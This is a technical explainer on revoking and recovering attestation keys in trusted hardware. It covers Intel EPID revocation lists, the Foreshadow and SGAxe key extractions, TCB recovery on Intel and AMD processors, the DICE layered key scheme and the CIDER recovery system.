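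Suppose the authority revokes a car at time t. If the attacker withholds every later heartbeat, the component can't give a message a timestamp later than t. Another car rejects those messages once its own clock passes t + T. That clock may be up to T behind, so the car could accept them until t + 2T at the latest. If T is 30 seconds, revocation takes effect within 60 seconds.

The list stays short because the component also locks itself if it receives any message dated more than T seconds ahead of its clock. The authority can therefore remove a pseudonym from the list after T seconds, since a component that missed the entry will lock itself when it receives a current message.

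Scopelliti and colleagues used an automated tool to prove the timing properties. They also simulated 400 cars, a tenth of them malicious, on a network that delivered only a fifth of heartbeats on time. When attackers discarded the heartbeats that listed their pseudonyms, the median revocation took 32 seconds, and 99% finished within 40 seconds.

A short T can also lock out honest cars that lose their connection, so Scopelliti and colleagues suggest a longer T where coverage is poor. With T at 15 minutes, revocation could take half an hour, which is still much faster than waiting weeks for pseudonyms to expire. A car that has been switched off for a long time would have to reconnect and check its status before rejoining.

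The guarantee holds only while the keys stay inside the protected component. A thief who extracts them can sign messages on another computer with any timestamp, and the component can't prevent it. Other cars would then have to check for the stolen pseudonyms themselves, and the authority would have to keep those pseudonyms on the list until they expired, so the list would no longer stay short.

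## How can a key be revoked when its holder is anonymous?

To put a certificate on a revocation list, an authority has to know which certificate to list. Some attestation schemes hide the signer from everyone, including the manufacturer. Intel used one of them, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), for its SGX processors until 2025. Under EPID, an authority can revoke a single device without learning which one it is, but it needs either a copy of the stolen key or a signature that the thief made with it. Without either, it can only revoke the whole group the device belongs to.

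### Group signatures and direct anonymous attestation

A group signature shows that some member of a group signed a message, but not which member. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, credits the idea to Chaum and van Heyst, who introduced it in 1991. The verifier uses one public key for the whole group, and each member signs with a different private key. One member's key can therefore leak while the others stay secret, unlike with batch keys.

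In most of these schemes, a manager can "open" any signature to identify the signer. That makes revocation easy, but it also lets the manager trace every member at any time without their knowledge. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen left this power out of direct anonymous attestation (DAA), their 2004 scheme for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted DAA.

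A chip using DAA signs in one of two modes. In the random-base mode, nobody can link two of its signatures, and nobody can revoke its key until a copy becomes public. In the named-base mode, each signature depends on the verifier's name, so a verifier can recognise a returning chip and refuse to deal with it. It can't warn other verifiers, because the chip's signatures look different to them. Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, add that privacy advocates disliked this mode because it let a verifier link a chip's transactions. The manufacturer also couldn't revoke a chip it later found to be compromised, because it had never learned the chip's key.

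Brickell and Li, both at Intel, designed EPID so that a key could be revoked even if only the thief had seen it, while signatures remained unlinkable.

### How a device joins and signs

*Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) describes how a device joins a group in the later version.

1. The device picks a random secret f. It sends the issuer a commitment, C = h₁^f · h₂^y, where h₁ and h₂ are public and y is another random number. The commitment ties the device to its choice of f without revealing it.
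2. The device gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows f and y. Such a proof convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
3. The issuer uses its own private key to turn C into a membership certificate, and sends this to the device.
4. The device stores f and the certificate, which together form its private key.

The issuer may know exactly which device has joined, but it never sees f.

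To sign a message, the device picks a random base B and computes

K = B^f

It puts B and K in the signature, with a zero-knowledge proof that the same f belongs to a valid membership certificate, which stays hidden. Because B and K are different each time, an observer can't tell whether two signatures share the same f. Computing K from f is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute f from K when the numbers are about 256 bits long.

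The 2010 version also made EPID more practical for small chips. It reduced the size of a signature from 2,800 bytes to 257, not counting any proofs about revoked devices, and the size of a private key from 670 bytes to 129.

### The three revocation lists

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation* sets out three lists, which the issuer publishes and the verifier checks in this order:

- **The group list** contains whole groups. Intel expected to use it rarely, for instance if someone exposed the issuer's private key or found a critical flaw in the members' software.
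- **The private-key list** contains the secrets of members whose keys have come to light. For each leaked secret f', the verifier computes B^f' and compares it with the K in the signature. If they match, the signer used a revoked key.
- **The signature list** contains the B and K from signatures that the issuer blames on a compromised member whose key it doesn't have. Anyone who signs must prove that their own f did not produce any of the listed signatures.

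Brickell and Li explain the need for the signature list with an example about copy protection. A server gives each genuine device its own key for decrypting films. A thief uses a stolen EPID key to get one of these film keys, builds it into a copying program and puts the program online, but never publishes the EPID key. Investigators can extract the film key from the program, look up which EPID signature the thief used to obtain it, and add that signature to the list.

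The verifier sends the signature list to the device along with its challenge, so the device doesn't need its own connection to the issuer.

A verifier may also keep a private blacklist. This works only if devices sign with a base derived from an agreed name, as in DAA's named-base mode. Intel suggests such a list for cases where a service distrusts a customer but lacks enough evidence to ask the issuer for a revocation.

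In the 2007 design, a joining device also gave the issuer a K calculated from a fixed base, which the issuer could list later if it learned that the device was compromised. The 2010 version has no such list, so knowing which device was compromised is not enough to revoke its key.

### A worked example

The checks are easier to follow with small numbers. In arithmetic modulo 23, one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

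Suppose a member has the secret f = 3 and picks the base B = 4. Then 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the signature contains B = 4 and K = 18. The private-key list holds two leaked secrets, 3 and 7. The verifier computes:

4^3 mod 23 = 18, which matches K

4^7 mod 23 = 8, which does not

The first result shows that the signer holds the leaked secret 3. If the list had contained only 7, the signature would have passed.

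Suppose that nobody has found the secret 3, but the issuer has listed another signature made with it, which contains B = 9 and K = 16. An honest member with f = 5 computes 9^5 mod 23 = 8. This differs from 16, so the member didn't make the listed signature.

The member can't simply send the verifier the 8, however. It would have to send the same 8 every time someone asked about this entry, and verifiers could use that to recognise it. In the 2007 protocol, the member disguises the comparison with a fresh random number x. With x = 2, it computes:

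U = 9^2 mod 23 = 12

V = 16^2 mod 23 = 3

W = 12^5 mod 23 = 18

The verifier accepts because V and W differ. The thief, whose secret is 3, would get W = 12^3 mod 23 = 3, the same as V, and fail. The member also has to prove in zero knowledge that it used the same x for U and V, and that the f in W is the one in its own signature. Otherwise the thief could make up a W that passes.

With a modulus of 23, anyone could find f by trying every possibility. At real sizes, that would take far too long.

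### What long lists cost

The slow step in these calculations is exponentiation, raising a number to a large power. If the private-key list has p entries and the signature list has s, the figures in Brickell and Li's 2010 paper give:

device: 4 + 3s exponentiations

verifier: 3 + p + 2s exponentiations, plus one calculation of another kind called a pairing

Leaked private keys cost the device nothing. Each entry on the signature list slows down every honest member of the group, every time it signs. It also makes the signature longer, because the device has to include another proof. With 200 entries, the device performs 604 exponentiations instead of 4. (A method of combining the proofs reduces the device's work per entry from three exponentiations to two.)

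Brickell and Li accepted this because they expected revocations to be rare. They assumed that, with good hardware protection, an attacker could extract a key only by physically attacking the chip. In 2007 they had also suggested keeping groups small. They calculated that revoking 2% of a group of 10,000 would produce a list of 200 entries. But a verifier sees which group a signer belongs to, so a smaller group hides its members less well. The issuer could also start a new group when a list got too long, and let unrevoked members move to it.

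Intel's SGX groups were much larger, each containing millions of machines according to Intel documentation cited in *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019). If Intel had revoked 2% of a group of one million by signature, every remaining member would have needed about 60,000 exponentiations to sign once.

The signature list can also grow faster than the number of stolen keys. Swami points out that a thief may make many signatures before the issuer reacts. The issuer can't tell whether they came from one key or many, so it has to list every signature it suspects. Intel's documentation describes a partial remedy. If the private key turns up later, the issuer adds it to the private-key list and deletes the signatures made with it from the signature list.

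### A stolen key that leaves nothing to list

In the copy-protection example, the thief's own program led investigators to a signature, but many thieves would leave no such clue. Suppose someone uses a stolen EPID key to pose as a protected server and reads the patient records a hospital sends it. The hospital has a valid signature from an unknown member of a large group. If the thief never publishes the key or the records, the issuer has no key to put on a revocation list and no reason to suspect that signature.

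EPID's random bases also prevent verifiers from limiting how many machines use the same key. Separate keys still help once the theft is discovered, because the issuer can then revoke one member without cutting off the rest.

The device's real owner may also lose privacy. Once f is on the private-key list, anyone who has kept old signatures can test which of them that device made. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for the revoked device. But if an attacker stole the key through software, the penalty falls on an owner who may have done nothing wrong. The thief can run the same test even before the issuer lists the key.

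### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Foreshadow* that attackers can steal EPID attestation keys using software alone. They extracted keys from the protected programs that Intel had written for SGX, which let them forge any attestation. They warned that the extracted keys affected millions of devices.

*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that Intel's attestation service approved attestations the researchers had forged. An attacker could have intercepted whatever a customer sent to a supposedly protected program, such as the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, or faked the program's results. With one leaked key, an attacker could have created any number of fake machines that customers couldn't distinguish from real ones until Intel revoked the key.

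The team had reported the attack to Intel in January 2018. Intel traced it to a wider flaw, which also let one virtual machine read another's data. The company issued updates to the processors' microcode, the low-level instructions that control how they work.

In June 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan announced another software attack, SGAxe. According to The Hacker News (2020), the attack recovered EPID keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation service trusted, so the researchers could pass off fake protected programs as genuine. Intel (2020) said that SGAxe relied on a flaw the company had disclosed in January and had since distributed a microcode fix for. Intel also planned to invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed and have patched machines obtain new ones, a process called TCB recovery.

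Flagging a whole group of processors works even when nobody knows which keys have been stolen. Intel grouped processors of the same type with the same TCB version, so a patched processor moved to a new group and received a new key. Intel's attestation service could then flag the old group. After a different flaw in 2019, the service returned "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE" for machines without the latest microcode. A verifier that rejected these machines would also have rejected any key secretly stolen from the old group, along with every honest owner who hadn't yet updated.

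TechRadar's *Intel chipsets hit by another major security flaw* reports that the SGAxe researchers saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only weak reassurance, since an attacker who kept the key secret would have left very little evidence.

### How anonymous were EPID's users?

Swami's 2017 review argued that Intel's version of EPID offered much less anonymity than the mathematics allowed. He made four main criticisms:

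- A processor had to show Intel a permanent identifier when it joined a group.
- The processor sent Intel an encrypted backup of its EPID private key. The encryption depended on two root secrets in the chip. Intel kept a copy of one and claimed not to keep the other, but outsiders couldn't check this. Swami advised users to assume that Intel knew the private key.
- Processors encrypted their signatures so that only Intel's service could verify them. Customers had to trust Intel's verdict, and Intel could have helped someone impersonate a protected program by giving a false one.
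- Part of the base B always identified the company that had requested the attestation. Swami concluded that SGX signatures were never truly unlinkable.

The last conclusion seems too strong. If the rest of the base was random, the fixed part would show which company a signature was for, but not which processor had made it.

Chen and colleagues also describe the permanent identifier that Intel collected, but reach a milder conclusion. They write that during attestation neither Intel nor the customer could tell which machine had signed, because the signed statement identified only the group. They disagree with Swami mostly about whether Intel could decrypt the backup. If it could, it could compute B^f for any processor and compare the result with K. If it couldn't, the processors stayed anonymous within their groups, provided the implementation was sound.

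*CacheQuote* found that Intel's EPID software leaked information through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious attestation provider could use the leak to link signatures, and the only attestation provider for SGX was Intel.

EPID also did not hide the customers from Intel. According to Chen and colleagues, each request to Intel's service revealed which company was asking, which program it was checking, who had signed that program, and 64 bytes of data that the program had supplied. EPID therefore protected processors' owners fairly well from the companies that received their attestations, but protection from Intel depended partly on trusting Intel.

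### Intel's return to individual certificates

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. It said that many products that used the service were no longer supported, and newer ones supported only attestation with ordinary certificates. Intel had already dropped EPID from its newer server processors. In 2022 it attributed that change mainly to data-centre customers, who wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Intel did not mention the stolen keys or the difficulty of revoking them in either explanation.

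Each processor now has its own certificate, which Intel can put on a conventional revocation list. Checking the list takes almost no time no matter how many processors Intel has revoked, and uncompromised processors do no extra work. Customers can also run their own verification services, so Intel no longer has to see every attestation. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* recommends this method for places where anonymity isn't allowed.

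Individual certificates make a secretly stolen key easier to deal with, though they don't reveal the theft by themselves. Verifiers can notice when many attestations use the same certificate and investigate. If they decide that a processor is compromised, Intel can revoke it without having its private key and without affecting millions of others. The drawback is that any verifier can recognise a processor it has seen before.

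A certificate that identifies a rented server reveals little about any one customer, because the machine belongs to a cloud company and may serve many customers. The loss of privacy would be much greater on a personal laptop or phone. Google's remote key provisioning avoids most of that loss, but phone owners have to trust Google to keep the phone's identity separate from the keys that apps see. EPID's designers, by contrast, wanted a system in which nobody could trace an unrevoked device.

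## How does TCB recovery restore trust after a flaw is patched, and how long does it take?

A revocation list is little help after a flaw like the one behind Foreshadow, because nobody can tell which machines' keys have been stolen. TCB recovery instead gives every patched machine a new key and tells verifiers which versions are out of date. It covers SGX and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's newer TEE for whole virtual machines.

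Under TCB recovery, a server's owner can still keep the flawed firmware or go back to it later. But the machine then has only its old key, which verifiers can recognise and refuse.

### The steps on an Intel processor

Each part of the TCB that Intel can update has a security version number, a counter that goes up when Intel fixes a security flaw in that part. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, outlined the recovery process for Intel. With the individual certificates that have since replaced EPID, it works like this:

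1. Intel fixes the flaw and raises the version number of the repaired part. Nobody can change the circuits of a chip in use, but new microcode can work around many hardware flaws.
2. The owner installs the update, usually by restarting the machine.
3. The processor computes a new key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from its root secret and the new version numbers. It uses the PCK to vouch for the key that signs its attestations.
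4. The owner fetches Intel's certificate for the new PCK, which states the version numbers that the key belongs to.
5. Intel publishes new reference data, a signed file that shows which combinations of version numbers are current and which have known flaws.
6. The verifier compares the machine's version numbers with the reference data and reaches a verdict.

Someone who stole the old PCK can't use it to pass as a patched machine, because Intel's certificate for that key shows the old version numbers.

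Intel's verdicts include more than "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate", and some fully patched machines never get a plain "UpToDate". A patched machine gets "ConfigurationNeeded" if it has a risky setting, such as hyper-threading, which lets two streams of instructions share a processor core. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the protected program must contain certain defences of its own. The verifier can't tell from Intel's data whether it does, and has to find out from whoever wrote the program.

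### Why old firmware can't compute the new key

The new key has to come from the same root secret as the old one, since nobody can put a new secret into the fuses. A one-way chain makes this safe. Suppose a chip's version numbers run from 1 to 4. The chip starts with the root secret and gets the seed for each lower version by hashing the one above it:

s(4) = root secret

s(3) = H(s(4))

s(2) = H(s(3))

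s(1) = H(s(2))

When the chip starts firmware version 2, its permanent code hashes the root secret twice, passes the result, s(2), to the firmware, and locks the root secret until the next restart. An attacker who breaks into version 2 gets s(2) and can hash it to get s(1), but getting s(3) would require reversing the hash, which is not feasible.

The manufacturer now fixes the flaw and releases version 3. The permanent code hashes the root secret only once, and the new firmware receives s(3), which the attacker has never seen. The new firmware can still compute s(2) and s(1).

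Anati describes the same relationship between versions at Intel and explains that it keeps stored data readable after a security update. Protected programs encrypt that data with keys that depend on the version, so new firmware must be able to compute the old keys.

AMD's chain runs from 255 down to 0, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). On its Milan processors, AMD uses separate chains in sequence for the Secure Processor's boot loader and main firmware and for the main cores' microcode, so a fix to any of them changes the final key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). A thief who gets the seed behind the VCEK, not just the key itself, can also compute the keys for older versions. That does little extra harm if verifiers already refuse those versions.

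### AMD's earlier key, which ignored the firmware version

AMD's first server processors with encrypted virtual machines, the Naples series, had an attestation key that depended only on the chip:

chip key = F(root secret)

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted such keys through flaws in the firmware. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the keys, and anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

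AMD had released fixes, but they didn't restore trust. The processors accepted any firmware that AMD had signed, including the flawed versions, so an owner could reinstall a flawed version and extract the key. Because the key stayed valid for the life of the chip, the owner could then install the latest patch and go on forging attestations. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could make the chips reject all existing firmware, but a customer would have had no way to check that a particular chip was running the replacement.

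One stolen key also endangered other machines, even if their firmware had no flaws. Cloud companies often move running virtual machines between servers. Before the first server sends a virtual machine's memory, it checks that the destination is a genuine AMD machine. A dishonest administrator with a key from any AMD server could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory if the customer had allowed such moves.

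Buhren and colleagues proposed computing the key in stages, so that it would depend on the versions of both the Secure Processor's operating system and the firmware that manages protected virtual machines:

s₁ = F(operating system version, root secret)

s₂ = F(firmware version, s₁)

chip key = F(s₂)

Only permanent code in the chip would have access to the root secret. Customers would ask AMD for the certificate that matched the version they required, and AMD could stop issuing certificates for flawed versions.

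The VCEK, which AMD introduced with Milan, follows the same principle. Its hash chain also allows a return to older keys, so a server already running new firmware can sign with its old key while AMD prepares the new certificates. Asad and colleagues explain that the attestation report gives both the firmware version that is running and the version used to derive the signing key. Verifiers should set a minimum for the key's version.

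### The extraction of the Milan seed

TCB recovery depends on keeping the root secret out of the firmware's reach, but Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's Milan processors through software alone. An attacker who controls the server's software and can replace its firmware, as a dishonest cloud company could, can then forge attestation reports for any firmware version, even one AMD hasn't released yet.

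The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes this first step as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware with the 2021 fix. Shen and Qin reported the second step, the extraction, in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD relayed an internal expert's view that it didn't need to act because the attacker first had to exploit the older flaw.

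That reply is hard to accept when the system is designed on the assumption that the cloud company is hostile. A server that always runs current firmware is safe from this attack, but a hostile operator can install the old firmware, extract the root secret, and then forge reports that show the current version. Version-based keys are meant to keep old firmware from being used this way.

AMD can't replace a secret held in fuses, so a firmware update can't restore trust in a chip whose secret has leaked. AMD could revoke the chip's certificates if it knew which chip was affected. Otherwise, a verifier has to decide whether to accept Milan chips at all, perhaps only from operators it trusts for other reasons. Some cloud companies use a different signing key, which AMD supplies so that customers can't identify individual chips. Shen and Qin note that this key reaches the chip through a channel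 protected by the VCEK, so switching to it probably wouldn't restore trust. They demonstrated extracting the secret only on Milan, the first generation with version-based keys.

### When recovery can succeed

Recovery can succeed only if an update can close the flaw and the root secret hasn't leaked. Foreshadow met both conditions. It extracted attestation keys, but a patched processor could compute new ones that couldn't be derived from the old ones. On Milan, recovery fails for any chip whose root secret someone has extracted. Recovery also fails against some physical attacks, such as reading the traffic between a processor and its memory, because no update can remove the weakness.

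AMD's handling of a microcode flaw also fits the intended pattern. Google researchers found that an attacker could load their own microcode into AMD processors. Shen and Qin report that AMD's fixes raised the version numbers, which lets verifiers require the patched versions. AMD (2025) disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. Fixes for three of the four affected embedded product lines had been available since 24 December 2024, and the fix for the fourth was targeted for May 2025.

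A manufacturer can also fix a flaw without raising every relevant version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers another flaw Shen reported, which requires physical access. A bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. On Milan, AMD left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so verifiers have to check the bit as well. The bit is weaker evidence than a version number, because compromised firmware could set it falsely but couldn't compute the key for a higher version.

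### How long the patches take to arrive

Honest owners can't recover until they have an update to install. For SGX machines that used EPID, the update had to come from the maker of the computer or its motherboard. The processor computes its keys before the operating system starts, so microcode that the operating system loads can't raise the version number. The new microcode has to be in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. A faulty BIOS update can damage the motherboard, so vendors test each product separately, and owners usually have to install the update by hand.

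To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six vendors: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. They searched the files for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws, made public between 2018 and 2020. The files contained about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first fix for one of these flaws on a particular product.

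HP took 25 days after a flaw became public to fix half of its product lines, the fastest of six vendors. Lenovo was the slowest at 125 days, and the median for the six was 52 days. Some products had a fix before the flaw was public, while others took many months.

The true delay was probably longer. Van Schaik and colleagues assumed that every product that could get a patch had received one by the end of the survey, which understates the delay for products that vendors abandoned. They also couldn't see when owners installed the updates, and they suspect that many never did. But some vendors had deleted old updates from their websites, which could make a fix look later than it was.

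Microsoft was generally faster, distributing microcode through Windows within a week for three of the six flaws and in 50 to 83 days for the others. These updates protected the computer but couldn't give it a new attestation key. Intel has since created a way for the operating system to raise the version number on machines that use individual certificates, which removes the wait for a BIOS update in some cases.

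Intel's schedule can add to the delay. For the flaws disclosed in August 2022, including the one that exposed the Secret Network's seed, Intel planned to complete TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after the disclosure. It brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines after van Schaik and colleagues reported their attack, but recovery for popular servers and desktops did not come until January 2023.

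### PowerDVD's choice

A company that relies on attestation has to decide what to do with customers whose machines are out of date. CyberLink faced this decision with PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers. The film industry's copy-protection rules required SGX. Before PowerDVD could play a disc, CyberLink's server checked the computer's attestation and sent the decryption keys to the computer.

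Many of PowerDVD's customers were home users, who were unlikely to keep updating their BIOS. CyberLink accepted machines that Intel's service reported as "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE" so those customers could keep watching films. Accepting these machines also meant that Intel's patches did nothing to protect the discs.

Van Schaik and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an unpatched laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack that had been public since 2018. They used those keys to pass off a program running outside SGX as genuine to CyberLink's server, which sent them the decryption keys. They could then play an unmodified disc in a free video player on a computer without SGX. The recovery did not protect CyberLink, because the old attestation keys still worked.

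They advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different decryption keys. If a pirated film appeared, the company could trace it to a group and revoke that group's key for future discs. This would limit the damage from accepting old machines, but it couldn't take back films that people had already copied.

### Grace periods and the 12-month delay

Intel's attestation service for EPID gave owners a fixed grace period to update before their machines became "out of date". The same policy applied to everyone because every verifier had to use Intel's service. Intel says some software companies wanted a longer period, some a shorter one, and some none.

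With individual certificates, verifiers can set their own policy. A cloud company that wants time to patch its servers can download the old data just before the new data comes out and use it until it expires, typically after 30 days. In the meantime, it installs the patches and fetches new PCK certificates, and then it switches to the new data. A verifier can also program its own rules for each service, including one that accepts expired data.

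Intel offers the reference data in two forms. It updates the "early" data around the time the flaw becomes public and the "standard" data, which verifiers get by default, later. In 2023 the delay was about six to eight weeks. Intel has since extended it to 12 months, as its forum moderator Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

Suppose Intel discloses a flaw on 1 March and releases a patch the same day. A verifier that uses early data and fetches it daily will reject unpatched machines from about 2 March. A verifier on the default setting may keep reporting them as "UpToDate" until the following March, and for up to 30 days more if it keeps each file until the file expires. Throughout that period, it will also accept forgeries made with keys extracted through the flaw.

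*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that different versions of the reference data used to be valid together for at most six weeks. Intel kept old data valid for up to six months after the recovery of March 2024, and for up to 12 months after the one in November 2024. Both versions carried a valid signature from Intel, so checking the signature alone didn't show which was newer. A cloud company could therefore leave its servers unpatched for a year and supply the older data to its customers' verifiers.

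Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and advertises its own fix in the same article, but Intel did change its system after Fortanix reported the problem in September 2024. By April 2025, Intel was publishing a signed list of evaluation numbers. The number goes up with each recovery, and each file of reference data includes one. A verifier can look up the newest number and refuse files that are too old. It can also request the data from a particular recovery, which helps if a second flaw appears before the first 12 months are over. Verifiers that don't check the number are still exposed.

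### Would immediate enforcement cut off honest users?

Intel defends grace periods by arguing that an immediate change to "out of date" could deny service to a large share of a verifier's users. The survey of BIOS updates supports this for the machines it covered. On the day a typical flaw became public, at least half of each vendor's product lines had no fix, so their owners couldn't have passed a strict check.

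Mistakes in the reference data can also shut out honest owners. Intel admitted in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* (Scott_R_Intel) that its early data for one recovery had been "over-enforcing". The data required a BIOS update on machines for which a lighter update should have been enough. Verifiers that had chosen the strictest setting therefore gave those machines a worse verdict than they deserved.

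These are good reasons for a grace period of some weeks or months, but they do little to justify a default of 12 months. Even Lenovo, the slowest vendor in the survey, had fixes for half its products after about four months. The survey also covered machines that depended on BIOS updates, whereas the 12-month delay applies to a system built for data centres, where professional staff maintain the servers and some updates no longer need a new BIOS. A data centre may still need months to restart thousands of busy machines, but it could ask its customers for that time. Under the current default, customers who don't know about the setting accept the risk unknowingly.

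A grace period becomes less useful the longer it lasts. Honest owners gradually install the patch, while an attacker who needs the flaw leaves their machine unpatched. After several months, neglected and hostile machines therefore make up a growing share of those still out of date.

How strict a verifier should be depends on what it stands to lose. A hospital can wait for an update before it sends patient records, but PowerDVD's customers would have lost a product they had paid for, perhaps permanently if their computer's maker never released an update. As a middle course, Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that a service could admit new machines only by invitation and block affected processor types while a known flaw remains open.

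Intel eventually cuts off old processors permanently. It first stops providing updates for a processor to the general market, though it may continue them for a fee. Later it stops examining the processor for flaws. From the next recovery after that date, Intel no longer returns a positive verdict for the processor to verifiers that use the newest reference data, even if nobody has ever extracted a key from the machine.

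## Can a device derive a new identity after its firmware is compromised?

A device can replace a stolen key by itself if the thief didn't also get the secrets from which the device computes its keys. It then has to run repaired firmware, which an attacker who controls the device can prevent.

Intel and AMD tie their processors' keys to version numbers. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard, ties a device's keys to a hash of its firmware. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016) describes the scheme for devices too cheap to include a separate security chip.

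### From the root secret to the application

A device starts its software in layers. A loader might start the main firmware, which then starts an application. DICE puts a small, usually unchangeable program in front of them. Every time the device starts, this program:

1. reads the root secret
2. computes a hash of layer 1
3. combines the two with a key derivation function (KDF), a one-way function that makes new secrets out of old ones
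4. erases its copies of the root secret and locks the original until the next reset
5. starts layer 1 and gives it the result, called the compound device identifier (CDI)

Layer 1 does the same for layer 2, and so on:

CDI(i+1) = KDF(CDI(i), hash of layer i+1)

The root secret takes the place of CDI(0). The higher layers don't need a hardware lock, because each can erase its own CDI from memory before it starts the next layer. An attacker who later breaks into the application finds only the application's secret.

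Because nobody can patch the unchangeable program, England and colleagues kept it simple enough that they expected it to have no exploitable bugs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) also allows a version that the manufacturer can update. Such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a verifier can't detect the update from the keys and has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

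### Certificates for each layer

Each layer also prepares an attestation key for the next one. Layer 1 computes a key pair from CDI(2) and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of layer 2. It passes the key pair, the certificate and CDI(2) to layer 2, and erases its own private key. The manufacturer certifies layer 1's public key in the factory. A verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer up to the application and read the hash of each layer.

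The same inputs always give the same keys, so layer 1's key stays the same as long as layer 1 does. This key is the stable device identity, which a verifier uses to recognize the device. The keys above it change with the firmware, so the verifier can use them to check what the device is running. England and colleagues therefore recommend a very simple first layer that the manufacturer never needs to change.

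### A worked example

Suppose a security camera has a small loader as layer 1, its main firmware as layer 2 and a video application as layer 3. The main firmware's hash is a7 and the application's is 51 (real hashes are much longer).

CDI(1) = KDF(root secret, hash of the loader)

CDI(2) = KDF(CDI(1), a7)

CDI(3) = KDF(CDI(2), 51)

An attacker exploits a bug in the main firmware while it is running and steals CDI(2). Replacing the firmware with malware wouldn't have revealed CDI(2), because the malware would have had a different hash and received a different secret. The attacker can also compute CDI(3) from CDI(2) and the next layer's hash, which isn't secret. With layer 2's private key, they can certify an application that the camera has never run.

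The manufacturer fixes the bug, and the patched firmware has the hash 3c. The next time the camera starts, it computes:

CDI(2) = KDF(CDI(1), 3c)

CDI(3) = KDF(CDI(2), 51)

| Secret | After the patch | Does the thief have the current value? |
|---|---|---|
| Root secret | Unchanged | No |
| CDI(1) and the device identity | Unchanged | No |
| CDI(2) and layer 2's key | New | No |
| CDI(3) and layer 3's key | New, although the application is the same | No |

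The old keys still produce valid signatures, so verifiers have to stop accepting the hash a7.

The patch would not have helped if the thief had stolen CDI(1). The thief could compute KDF(CDI(1), 3c) and do the same for every later version. The manufacturer would have to patch layer 1, which would change the device identity, so the factory certificate would no longer match. The camera couldn't use its old key to certify the new identity, because the thief has the old key too. Someone would have to confirm in another way that the new key belongs to the camera, perhaps by connecting to it directly.

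If the thief has the root secret, no firmware update can help, as was the case with AMD's Milan processors. The manufacturer can then only revoke the camera's certificate.

### What each update costs

Every update changes the keys of the patched layer and all the layers above it. The device issues the new layer certificates itself when it starts. But if a customer has registered or certified one of the old keys, they have to register or certify its replacement. Verifiers also need the patched layer's new hash before they can accept it.

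Stored data is harder to deal with. A device can seal data by encrypting it with a key that only particular firmware can obtain. If that key depends on the firmware's hash, the patched firmware can't read what the old version sealed.

England and colleagues describe several remedies. The simplest is a sealing key that is the same for all firmware on the device. This key still works after an update, but anyone who steals it can also read whatever the device seals after the patch. Another remedy, similar to Intel's version-based keys, gives firmware version n the keys for versions 0 to n.

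The device can also create a migration key for one particular update:

migration key = KDF(CDI(1), "migrate", old hash, new hash)

Layer 1 gives this key only to firmware with one of the two hashes. The old version encrypts its data with the key, the device restarts, and the new version decrypts the data. But an attacker who controlled the old version could already have read everything it could unseal, so the owner should replace any passwords or keys in that data.

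### Why a new key doesn't prove recovery

Malware that overwrites layer 2 gets a new key too, so a verifier has to check that the certificate contains the hash of the patched firmware. Even if the hash is right, an attacker may have broken in again since the device started.

The device may also never install the patch that would give it a safe key. The current firmware usually downloads updates, so an attacker who controls it can block the download. England and colleagues conclude that a device needs separate, well-protected recovery firmware if nobody can repair it in person.

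### Forcing a device to run the patch

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) describes CIDER, a system built for this purpose. In the paper's terms, a server "dominates" a device if it can choose any code and make the device run it within a limited time. Attestation only lets the server find out what the device is running.

CIDER has a protected startup program and a timer that resets the device when it runs out. Only a message signed by the server can extend the timer. An ordinary watchdog timer, which restarts a device that has crashed, would not be enough because malware could keep extending it.

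1. After a reset, CIDER computes the DICE keys and locks the root secret.
2. It looks for a boot ticket, a signed permission from the server to start the current firmware, which contains a nonce from the previous start.
3. If there is no valid ticket, CIDER runs a small recovery program that contacts the server. The server sends either a ticket or a patch, and the device restarts. CIDER checks the server's signature before it installs a patch.
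4. Before it starts the firmware, CIDER locks its own code against changes and starts the timer.
5. While the firmware runs, it attests to the server to obtain its next boot ticket and signed extensions for the timer.

If the server's operator discovers that a firmware version is compromised, the server stops issuing tickets and extensions for it. The timer eventually runs out, and CIDER installs the patch regardless of what the malware does.

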